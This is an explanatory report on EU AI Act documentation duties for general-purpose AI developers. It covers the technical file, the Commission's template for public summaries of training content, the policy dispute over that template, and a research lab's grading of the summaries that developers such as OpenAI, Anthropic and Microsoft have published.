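Some answers, such as details of a security weakness, may be too sensitive for any customer to see. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify them and give the customer only its conclusion. The customer and supplier could arrange this by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead would need official guidance, because Article 25(4) frames the duty as owed to the customer.

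Smaller companies may use a simplified version of the Annex IV file, on a form the Commission must provide. This should save them some writing, but the hiring company won't learn from the form how Alder's developer labelled its data.

### The encouragement to publish

The final Transparency Chapter has one sentence on making the documentation public, in which signatories are "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose some or all of it to promote public transparency. Because they are only encouraged to consider disclosure, a signatory that never considers it breaks no commitment. The third draft contains an identical sentence.

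Other parts of the text did change, and some of the changes reduced what developers have to record. The draft required a developer that built on someone else's model to attach or link to that model's documentation, or state that it was inaccessible. The final form only requires the developer to name the model. The final list of data sources also omits the draft's separate category for data annotated or created through third parties. Developers now describe annotation methods in the field on how they obtained and selected their data, and downstream companies don't receive that field.

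Developers have a commercial reason to publish part of the file anyway. Schnurr points out that if they put general information about a model online, such as its purpose and main functions, they don't have to answer the same questions for each customer. Much of the downstream column would count as general information, including the acceptable-use policy, the intended uses and the software requirements.

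The numbers in the authorities' column are harder to disclose separately. The form allows developers to estimate energy use from computing power, and a rival could make roughly the same calculation in reverse. If Alder's developer published the energy use, it might therefore also reveal the computing power it wanted to keep secret.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

The files that developers compile for authorities are confidential, so outsiders can't survey them. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked instead at what developers write publicly on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They collected the site's public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the AI Office gained the power to fine model developers. The sample included about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages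 that describe a model, dataset or demonstration app), more than a million discussions and over 70 million change records. They searched these for the Act's name, abbreviation and number, and two people independently labelled the matches.

Only 1,394 model cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act, as did 41 discussions and 132 change records. About four-fifths of these cards contained a short statement on compliance or responsibility. Some owners wrote that their model complied, while others told users that compliance was the user's responsibility. The statements were more often about who was responsible than how anyone had complied, so a downstream company could seldom use them in its own documentation.

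In nine cards, model owners claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One owner treated 10^23 operations as a threshold in the Act, but the figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users alleged violations in 15 discussion threads, but a single user had opened ten of them, and other people reported that user as a spammer in three. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, gave upcoming requirements of the Act as one reason for retiring them, which can be easier than documenting them.

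The count by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that the gap in documentation calls for immediate action, including automated checks by the platform. Datasets and demonstration apps are not general-purpose models, and many of the models on the platform are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose. Developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to compile the technical file. The search also missed developers who documented a model properly without naming the Act, text in languages other than English, and repositories with restricted access. The researchers point out that a card that doesn't mention the Act is not evidence of a breach.

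Earlier research that examined the content of the documentation is more worrying. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards and found that developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. Kapitsaki checked 11,682 cards for popular datasets and found that only 3.47 percent described where the data came from. If a developer never recorded the source of a dataset, a company that trains on it will struggle to complete the data fields on the form.

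### Where the file goes wrong

A file that is accurate at release can soon become outdated. Suppose Alder's developer trains the model further on legal texts and releases it as Alder 1.1, but the file still describes version 1.0. The hiring company may switch to the new version without knowing that its earlier tests no longer apply. The form has fields for the date of the last update and the versions it covers, and the developer should check both before every release. It should also notify its customers of the change, because they won't know to ask about it.

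Even specialists can be unable to tell whether one document covers two versions of a model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published a summary of training content for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. One summary might be enough if Sol is built on Luna, but AIAL could not tell why only Luna had one. A sentence in the summary naming the versions it covered would have made clear whether it also applied to Sol.

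Records of training decisions are the hardest to recover. The form has a field of about 200 words for explaining how and why the developer made its key choices. For example, an engineer may have removed a set of web forums because the posts were abusive or repetitive, or because a lawyer objected. Once that engineer has left, the code will show that the forums are missing but may not show why. Developers should therefore record their reasons and the alternatives they rejected when they make each choice. They should also agree with their cloud supplier, before training starts, on the energy data it will provide.

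Other answers are true but too general to be useful. The form makes such answers easy to give, because its sample description of the architecture, "a transformer architecture", applies to nearly every large language model. Its sample account of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word and then learns from human preferences, would also suit many models with few changes. For intended uses, Alder's developer could fill the field with "a variety of language tasks". It would be far more useful to tell the hiring company that the developer tested Alder on CVs in English and German but no other language, and found that it often misread employment dates in scanned documents.

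## Filling in the public summary of training content

Alder's developer can keep almost all of its technical file confidential, but it must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the mandatory form. It appeared on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. A developer must publish the completed form by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model to the public.

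The summary covers every stage of training and every kind of data, whether or not copyright protects it. It starts with general information about the model, then lists the data sources, and ends with how the developer handles opt-outs and illegal content. Developers may leave out material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it.

### Comprehensive in scope, but not technically detailed

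Under Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. No type of source may be missing, so a developer that used web pages, a private database and its users' emails has to mention all three, but it can describe each of them briefly. The recital suggests, for example, listing the main datasets and explaining the other sources in narrative form. The Commission concludes that a list of individual works would be more than a summary.

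The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a slide presentation of the first outline, gave the aim as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The Commission says in the final notice that it requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. Developers must therefore name large public datasets, which anyone can download, but need to say almost nothing about licensed ones. They do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

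### Provider, model and size

The developer identifies itself and the exact version of the model, then gives the month in which it last collected data and the date the model went on the EU market. For each modality, or type of data, it ticks the range that covers the amount left after cleaning and filtering.

| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
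| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video (separately) | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

Alder's developer would tick the highest range for text whether it used 12.5 trillion tokens or 50 trillion. The upper end of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its lower end. The Commission chose broad ranges to protect the mix of sources. In the text it approved, the footnote that should support this choice reads "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach" and names no case.

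The developer also describes the kinds of content, such as fiction or press articles, and the languages, especially the EU's official ones. The company that ranks job applications with Alder could learn from this field whether the training data included Polish, but not how much Polish it contained.

### Public datasets

A public dataset is a collection that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free. The developer must name each "large" one and link to it if possible. A dataset is large if it supplies more than 3 percent of the material of any one type that the developer took from public datasets.

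Suppose Alder's developer took 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets. A text dataset then counts as large if it has more than 3 percent of that total, or 150 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, has only 26 billion, so the developer can leave it unnamed and cover it in a general description of the smaller datasets. At most 33 text datasets can count as large, since 34 shares of more than 3 percent would add up to more than 100 percent. The developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a dataset, because it has to measure the whole dataset.

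Snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages, count as public datasets. A developer that gets its web text there names the archive and explains in general terms how it selected the pages, but does not have to list the websites. A publisher can look up its own site in Common Crawl's index, but the index won't show which pages the developer kept.

### Licensed and other private datasets

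For data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives, the developer states only that it has such licences and which types of data they cover. Alder's entry for its news archive would be "yes" and "text". The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements because they are parties to them. The newspaper that licensed the archive does know, but a freelance journalist who wrote for it may not.

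The developer must name other private datasets, such as those bought from a data broker, only if they are "publicly known". Otherwise, it describes their content in general terms, including whether they contain personal data or copyrighted material.

### Crawled websites

The template requires more detail when a developer collects web pages itself or has a contractor do it. The developer must name the crawlers, the programs that visit and copy pages, and state their purpose and the period of collection. It must also describe how the crawlers behaved, for example whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid.

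The developer then ranks the internet domains, such as example.com, by the amount of content it took from each, and lists the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For a developer that crawled two million domains and trained on content from all of them, the rule works out as follows:

- **Large company:** 10 percent of 2,000,000 is 200,000, so it lists 200,000 domains.
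- **Small company:** 5 percent of 2,000,000 is 100,000, but the cap of 1,000 is lower, so it lists 1,000 domains.

The large company leaves 1.8 million domains unlisted, and the small one leaves 1,999,000. A small company's list stops growing once the company has crawled 20,000 domains. The concession depends on the company's size, not the model's, so a start-up with few staff and a very large crawl benefits most.

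Large websites usually supply a disproportionate share of a crawl, so the listed tenth of domains may account for most of the text but will still omit most site owners. A poet's own website will probably be too small to appear, and if she publishes on a blogging platform, the list may show only the platform's name. The template defines a domain name as the top and second level, which would reduce bbc.co.uk to "co.uk" if taken literally. Developers should instead list the name the site's owner registered.

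The rule is also unclear for models trained on several types of data. Developers must compile the list "in a representative manner across all modalities". Open Future says they could read this as allowing one combined ranking, and fears that large text sites would then push important sources of images or video off the list. If a developer ranks sites by file size, image and video sites could instead push out text sites, because one three-megabyte photograph takes up as much space as half a million words of plain text. The better reading is a separate top 10 percent for each type of data, with a note on how the developer measured size.

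For unlisted domains, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain and trained on protected content from it. This is voluntary but should take little effort, because a developer has to rank all its domains to find the top 10 percent and so already has the full list to check.

### User data, synthetic data and other sources

The developer states whether it trained on users' interactions with its models and whether it used data from its other services, such as email or social media. If it used data from other services, it describes those services in general terms. An Alder user would learn that the developer trains on conversations, but not whether it used hers. The European Commission refers people to the companies' privacy statements for more about personal data. The section does not cover data that business customers supply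 to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

Synthetic data are outputs of one AI model that a developer uses to train another. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that produced them and link to its summary, if there is one. It must also provide information about unreleased models it used, including its own. Without this rule, a company could train an in-house model on pirated books, train its public model on the in-house model's output, and never mention the books. The developer has to describe the in-house model's training data only if it knows what they were, and only in as much detail as rightsholders and others need or as is necessary to prevent such evasion.

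A final category covers everything else, such as printed books that the developer scanned and answers that it paid people to write. The developer describes these sources in its own words. "Digitised books" would identify the type of source, but a novelist would need to know at least which publishers or library the books came from to judge whether hers might be among them.

### Opt-outs and illegal content

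The developer must describe how it respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, including the technical signals it recognises. If it obtained datasets from others, it also describes the signals those parties honoured, where applicable. It states whether it has signed the Code of Practice. The Commission encourages it to link to its copyright policy if that policy is public.

The template does not specify which signals a developer must respect. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard and developers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a blog of the technology trade association CCIA, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against mandating "ineffective" opt-out mechanisms that would make AI development more expensive. A developer can therefore complete this field accurately while ignoring a signal that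 a publisher considers binding.

The last field is for measures against illegal content, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyright works. The developer gives a general description and does not have to reveal trade secrets. Alder's developer could write that it blocked a list of known piracy sites before crawling and ran a classifier over the remaining pages to find terrorist material. Unlike a stock phrase about filtering, this description would give readers something to question, and it would not help anyone evade the filter.

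### New versions and modified models

Several models can share a summary if its content would be identical for each, and the summary must name them all. If the training data differ, a version built on an earlier model needs its own summary, which has to cover only the additional data. For Alder 1.1, which was trained further on legal texts, the developer would describe those texts and link to the summary for Alder 1.0.

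The same applies to a company that modifies someone else's model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself, and the company must also name the original model. Readers then have to follow the links to see the rest, and may find no summary there if the original is still covered by the grace period for models released before August 2025. When developers do publish summaries for these older models, they may leave out information that they can no longer find or that would be disproportionately difficult to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap.

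A developer that keeps training a model already on the market should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially. Open Future fears that companies will present successors to older models as updates to prolong the grace period. This could happen because the notice does not define the difference between an update and a new model.

### The dispute over the draft

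The AI Office received over 430 responses to its 2024 consultation on general-purpose models. According to its January 2025 slides, rightsholders and civil society groups wanted developers to disclose every work they used for training or testing. Industry opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, specific data-processing methods, and the data's precise composition. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) accepted that the summary should be detailed enough to help rightsholders, provided it protected trade secrets and avoided an excessive burden.

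CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) describes a rival template that CCIA published. Under it, companies would state the types of data (such as podcasts or books), the main sources (such as "large public datasets"), and how they selected and used the material.

*Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), written for Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, proposed a middle course in which developers would name every dataset but not every work. The proposal had some support within the industry, including from a contributor at the AI platform Hugging Face, whose post *EU Training Data Transparency* praised an earlier version for addressing the necessary trade-offs.

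| Item | Open Future and Mozilla, September 2024 | AI Office outline, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Totals, and the size of each dataset | A figure for each type of data, overall and by source | One of three ranges for each type of data |
| Public datasets | All named | Named if above 5 percent of the category | Named if above 3 percent for any type of data |
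| Licensed data | Source, licence and whether it is exclusive | Size by type of data | Whether there are licences, and types of data |
| Other private datasets | Source and any licence | Large ones listed and described | Named only if publicly known |
| Crawled domains | Top 5 percent or 100,000 for each type of data, with weights | Top 10 percent for each type of data | Top 10 percent, "representative" across types |
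| Small companies | No separate rule | Top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, unless the model poses systemic risk | Top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whatever the risk |
| Processing | Filtering, sampling, labelling and anonymisation | Opt-outs and content the developer considers unwanted | Opt-outs and illegal content |

Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025) again asked for a complete list of datasets or, failing that, a much lower threshold. It warned that a company could split Common Crawl by language to stay below the threshold, and that a single threshold for all types of data would favour bulky video over text. The final template lowers the threshold, applies it to each type of data and prohibits splitting.

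Most of the other changes after January favoured confidentiality. Open Future attributes them to industry lobbying, and they match several of industry's objections, but the Commission gives a different reason. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, says in the press release reproduced in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* that "an easy-to-use document" helps developers comply and builds trust in AI. The Commission also says it weighed trade secrets against people's need to exercise their rights, but it does not explain why, for instance, it removed the total size of licensed data.

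Open Future's complaint that the Commission watered down its proposal is right about licensed data and processing, but less so about domains. Under either of the blueprint's limits, the developer of a text model trained on two million domains would list 100,000 of them, half as many as the final rule requires of a large company. However, the blueprint's summary would also have shown how much each domain contributed.

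Industry did not get everything it wanted either. The final template requires the names of datasets and domains, which is more detail than CCIA's version would have provided. In June 2025, CCIA Europe (2025) asked the Commission to postpone the rules because the template and other essential documents were still missing, but the Commission kept the original date.

IFPI and the other members of the rightsholders' coalition said the template does not provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training, and called on the Commission to revisit it. The AI Office had already left their main demand, a list of works, out of its January outline.

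### What a rightsholder can do with a complete summary

A regional newspaper that finds its domain in a complete and accurate summary knows that the developer scraped its site and trained on at least some of the content. It can search its server logs from the stated period for the named crawler. If the crawler copied articles after the newspaper had opted out in a form that the law recognises, the newspaper has good grounds for a claim. It can also ask the developer to license its content, and block the crawler.

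The newspaper still can't tell from the summary which articles the developer used or how much they contributed to the model. If its domain is missing from the list, the developer may have taken less from it than from the listed sites, or obtained its articles through Common Crawl or another website. A novelist is worse off, because her publisher's site may not carry the text of her book.

The AI Office can check whether a developer completed the template correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used a particular work. For disputes over whether a work was used, the Commission suggests mediation or the courts. It refers to Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, under which a court can order the disclosure of certain information in an infringement case. The rightsholder may need some evidence of infringement before a court will order disclosure.

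Lack of proof can obstruct a claim, as a case against Google shows. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued over the use of its news articles by Google's Gemini chatbot. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) describes it as the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the judges.

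A summary listing the publisher's domain could have supplied some of the missing support. It would not have resolved Szpunar's other objection, that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use covered by the press publishers' right in the case. He considered the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible because Gemini had presumably retrieved the articles to write those answers. The mandatory part of the summary does not cover this kind of retrieval, although the Commission acknowledges in the notice that retrieved material can strongly influence a model's output. A fully compliant summary could therefore omit the use of the articles that Szpunar thought the court should examine.

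### Guidance and review since July 2025

The Commission's later guidance is mainly an FAQ, which repeats the notice and calls the template the "sole guidance" for writing summaries. In one place, the Commission overpromises by telling rightsholders that they will receive "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets". The template requires only general descriptions of private datasets that are not publicly known, and almost nothing about licensed ones. Developers should follow the template, and rightsholders should not expect more than it requires.

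In the notice, the Commission said it might review the template before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Late that month, the French version of the European Commission's download page, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public* (2025), still offered the July 2025 text. The European Parliament had asked in March for an improved, regularly revised template and for transparency rules that also cover retrieval.

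Changes may now come through copyright law instead. From 29 September to 3 November 2026, the Commission consulted rightsholders, AI companies and others on possible new measures, including on the use of protected content in AI (European Commission, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*). Creative Commons used the consultation to call for best practices and mechanisms to put the template into effect. Two weeks after the consultation closed, Germany and ten other EU countries urged the Commission to propose new legislation to protect copyright in the age of AI (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026).

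## Checking the summaries developers have published

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for the summaries of training content that developers publish under the AI Act and grades them against the Commission's template. By early December 2026, it had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its results page, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Small open-source developers earned most of the top grades. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness.

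### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which paid for the research. They divided the template into 242 checks, each on one piece of information. For example, the template has a single field for the developer's name and contact details, but the lab checks them separately. Thirty checks concern the document as a whole, such as whether readers can find it. Another 46 concern crawled data, the most for any kind of source.

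Every check tests one of six qualities.

| Grade | Quality | What the assessors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Clarity | Unambiguous wording |
| Transparency | Completeness | All the relevant and necessary information |
| Transparency | Consistency | The same terms, format and structure throughout |
| Transparency | Correctness | Accurate and reliable information |
| Usefulness | Accessibility | A document that is easy to obtain and navigate |
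| Usefulness | Comprehension | Information that the intended readers can understand and interpret |

An assessor gives each check a score of 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient, and 0 if it is missing or fails the test. Each score is multiplied by a weight, which is higher for more important questions. Suppose three checks have weights of 3, 2 and 1 (invented figures), and a summary scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them. It earns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 of 6 possible points, or 67 percent. The lab converts the percentages into letters from A+ to F.

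The lab excludes questions that don't apply from the calculation. For example, if a developer answers that it used no synthetic data, the lab ignores the follow-up questions about which models generated it. The lab treats optional fields as required because the researchers wanted to reward developers that volunteer more than the minimum.

Apertus, a family of open language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest in the first round of grading, with 92.90 percent for transparency and 97.14 percent for usefulness. Its summary, a PDF covering four models, follows the template closely. The developers filled in every field, marking those that didn't apply, but lost a few points for irrelevant detail.

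Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with 33.30 and 24.54 percent. It did about as well as Apertus on general information, and the two tied at 87.04 percent on the transparency of the document as a whole. The gap came from data sources, where Phi-4 scored 3.7 percent for transparency on public datasets, compared with 100 percent for Apertus. Under public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Its summary omitted the questions on the source and use of personal data.

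The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft. It released Phi-4 in December 2024, so no summary is due until August 2027, and it never described the file as a public summary under the Act. The researchers graded the file because it resembled the template and was in the model's repository, where people would look for a summary.

### From five documents to eighty

In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in the EU without any meaningful summary. Each company had published only a short passage on training data in its general documentation. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 was a single sentence mentioning public internet data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

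In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched with search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, legal pages and technical papers by hand. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Besides the Apertus summary, they found summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Bielik from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Bria 3.2 from Bria AI. The Phi-4 file brought the total to five documents. In late March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still reported that four providers had a summary.

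The large developers began to publish summaries as 2 August 2026 approached, when the AI Office gained the power to fine them. The summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model reached the EU market, although the template requires publication by the day of release. By 7 August, AIAL had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. In early December, it counted 80 summaries and thought 46 more were missing. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish when the legal duty alone had not.

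Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* is a separate collection made just before enforcement. It covers eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard attributed the absences mostly to the longer deadline for older models. That deadline doesn't explain the absence of Mistral, which released its Mistral 3 models in December 2025, or of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Maynard calls the company's current flagship.

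The number of summaries roughly doubled between August and December, but developers were also releasing new models, so the share of models with a summary barely changed. In August the lab had found summaries for 39 of the 59 models on its two lists, or 66 percent. In December it had found 80 of 126, or 63 percent. Twenty of the 80 are Microsoft's, and several of those describe older models, such as Phi-2, for which no summary is due yet.

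The count of missing summaries is less certain than the count of published ones, and AIAL calls its analysis preliminary. Of the 46 models on its December list of missing summaries, 14 are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. Some may not need their own summary, because one summary can cover several models trained on the same data. But the list also seems to omit some developers. In August, AIAL named Alibaba and Moonshot among the Chinese companies with notable recent models, yet in December neither was on its list of published summaries or its list of missing ones. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had published by then.

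The summaries are hard to check partly because developers publish them wherever they like. OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Hugging Face presented the summary for SmolLM3 as an interactive web page, and Maynard had to extract the text from the page's source code. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes that the AI Office host all summaries on one portal, with an online form for completing them. A portal would also make it easier to see which summaries are missing.

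### Small developers and large ones

The table gives the range of grades for each developer in early December 2026.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | 1 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
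| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

The researchers argue in Tech Policy Press that if small teams can complete the template, well-funded companies can too. This is mostly right, but the template is often easier for small developers to complete. Apertus's developers used no private datasets, user data or crawler of their own, so they could answer "no" and skip the fields that cause large companies the most trouble. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Its summary earned high grades but gives the public few details about the training data.

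The amount of training data is a weaker excuse for poor transparency. SmolLM3 is a small model, but its developer, Hugging Face, ticked the same size range for text as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, more than 10 trillion tokens. Hugging Face still scored 96 percent for transparency on its public datasets. A company's size doesn't determine its grade either, since NVIDIA received a B for transparency on its Nemotron 3 models. DeepSeek, known for models that anyone can download, got a D+ on both measures.

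In its August review, AIAL found the same omissions in many summaries. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most named Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages, but not the version they used. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers. In the field on illegal content, xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. Companies also hedged. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it used that measure for the model in question.

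### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the template's structure. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) scores it 67.59 percent for transparency and 47.52 percent for usefulness, and attributes the lost points mainly to general answers where the template encourages detail. The lab graded a version last updated on 26 June. OpenAI's current online version is dated 29 July but labelled "v1", so readers can't tell what changed.

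| Field | What the template requires | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled domains | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | Kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" |
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link if possible | "Text from Common Crawl" |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the types of data | "Other", with text, images, video and audio ticked |

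OpenAI's answer about crawled domains names no domains. A newspaper might guess that it falls under "community and general-interest sites", but it can't tell whether OpenAI crawled its site. The lab that assessed the summary rated this omission as severe and gave the section on crawled data 24.1 percent for usefulness.

OpenAI has a partial excuse because the Commission worded the rule badly. In the field's title, the Commission asks for a "summary" of the most relevant domain names. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported confusion over how developers should rank the domains. But this confusion is about which domains to list, and a developer could choose a ranking method and explain it.

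OpenAI's summary names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as roughly 2018 to December 2025. But OpenAI introduced GPTBot only in 2023, and the summary names no earlier crawler. A newspaper that searches its server logs for GPTBot will therefore find nothing from the first five years of that period.

Common Crawl's archive comes in dated snapshots, each containing different pages. Without the dates, a website owner can't look up which of its pages were in the copy that OpenAI used. OpenAI partly describes how it selected pages, saying that it applied opt-out signals aimed at GPTBot where available and consulted a US government list of piracy sites when deciding what to exclude.

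OpenAI also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none of them. Under the template's 3 percent threshold, it could leave every image dataset unnamed only if it used at least 34, since 33 datasets at 3 percent each add up to only 99 percent. The same applies to audio and to video. This is possible, but OpenAI more likely left out at least one name it should have given.

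OpenAI did not give a yes or no answer about licensed data. It said its broad partnerships "may include" the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. A journalist whose publisher has a deal with OpenAI can't tell from this whether the deal supplied training data. OpenAI described the content of other private datasets only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

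OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, and "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT. An ordinary reader who stops at the "no" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI explains below these answers that it may do so, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs.

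Readers still learn much more from the document than from the sentence OpenAI published about GPT-5. They learn the current crawler's name, the latest collection date, the piracy list, and that GPT-5.4 produced some of the training data. But the summaries are less useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives the same answers, almost word for word, on domains, Common Crawl and licensing. Apart from dates, the main differences are that GPT-5.5's video data falls in a larger size range and that OpenAI used newer models to generate its synthetic data.

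### Replies from the companies and the AI Office

Blankvoort and colleagues report that when Euractiv asked in January 2026 why there were no summaries, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. The Commission had released the template six months earlier. Parts of it were unclear, but small teams had already completed it.

Open Future suspected other motives. Companies could be waiting for a rival to publish first, since they faced no fines until August 2026. They might also not want to reveal that they all train on much the same public data, which would make their lists of domains nearly identical. No company had published such a list by August, so outsiders could not test this idea.

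The lab asked the four providers it had identified in January to discuss its findings. Only the Apertus team had responded by the time the paper was written. The team confirmed the problems and promised to address them in its next summary, but its later summary for Apertus v1.5 received a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

In January, the Commission was already questioning whether the leading companies complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. The lab reports, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. The Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, included questions on copyright.

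### Weaknesses of the grades

One of the two assessors scored each summary, and the other then went through the scores with the first and asked for clarification where necessary. They recorded no disagreement, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because the second assessor had already seen the first one's answers. Scoring separately would have given a better idea of how much the grades depend on personal judgement.

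Counting optional fields as required makes the grades a poor measure of legal compliance. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* describes the template as a minimum that providers may choose to exceed, so a developer could meet the minimum and still lose points. Counting optional fields makes sense for a ranking meant to encourage openness, but OpenAI's D+ does not by itself prove a breach. The missing list of domains is better evidence of one, because the template requires that list.

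The assessors can't check whether an answer is true. Maynard makes the same point about his own collection, in which every answer is the developer's assertion. The lab gave OpenAI's section on private datasets 100 percent for correctness, although outsiders don't know which datasets OpenAI obtained. In practice, "correctness" can mean only that an answer fits the question and doesn't conflict with public information.

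Because the scoring drops irrelevant questions, Apertus received 100 percent for transparency on user data after its developers said they had used none. OpenAI said it had used some, so it had to describe the data, and it scored 74 percent. A developer that had used such data would therefore get a better grade by denying it than by admitting it and giving an imperfect description. Only someone with access to the company's records, such as the AI Office, could detect the lie.

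The usefulness grade is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test their framework with rightsholders or other users, so the grade reflects what the assessors expect such people to find useful. OpenAI's vague section on private datasets received 100 percent for usefulness because the lab scored only comprehension under that heading, and a vague answer can be easy to understand.

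The overall scores also depend on how the lab combines the sections. The paper describes the total as an average of the section scores, but the published totals don't match. For usefulness, the sections average 70 percent for SmolLM3 and 83 percent for Bielik, whereas the published totals are 86 and 71. The lab seems to have pooled the points from all sections, so sections with more or heavier checks count for more. Either approach is reasonable, but the choice reverses the order of the two models. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too wide for any such choice to close.

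Mozilla's involvement is another reason for some caution. Gahntz helped draft the more demanding template that Mozilla and Open Future proposed in 2024, so he is not a neutral judge of how much developers should disclose. But the lab publishes its notes and a link to each summary, so readers can check that OpenAI named no domains.

Better answers to the template might still leave out how and why developers chose their data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing a dataset's contents won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. For example, a complete list of GPT-5.5's sources would not explain why OpenAI removed some pages as low-quality and kept others.

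### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An older project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on much more than training data. "Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company out of 100, using 100 indicators that cover how the company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it.

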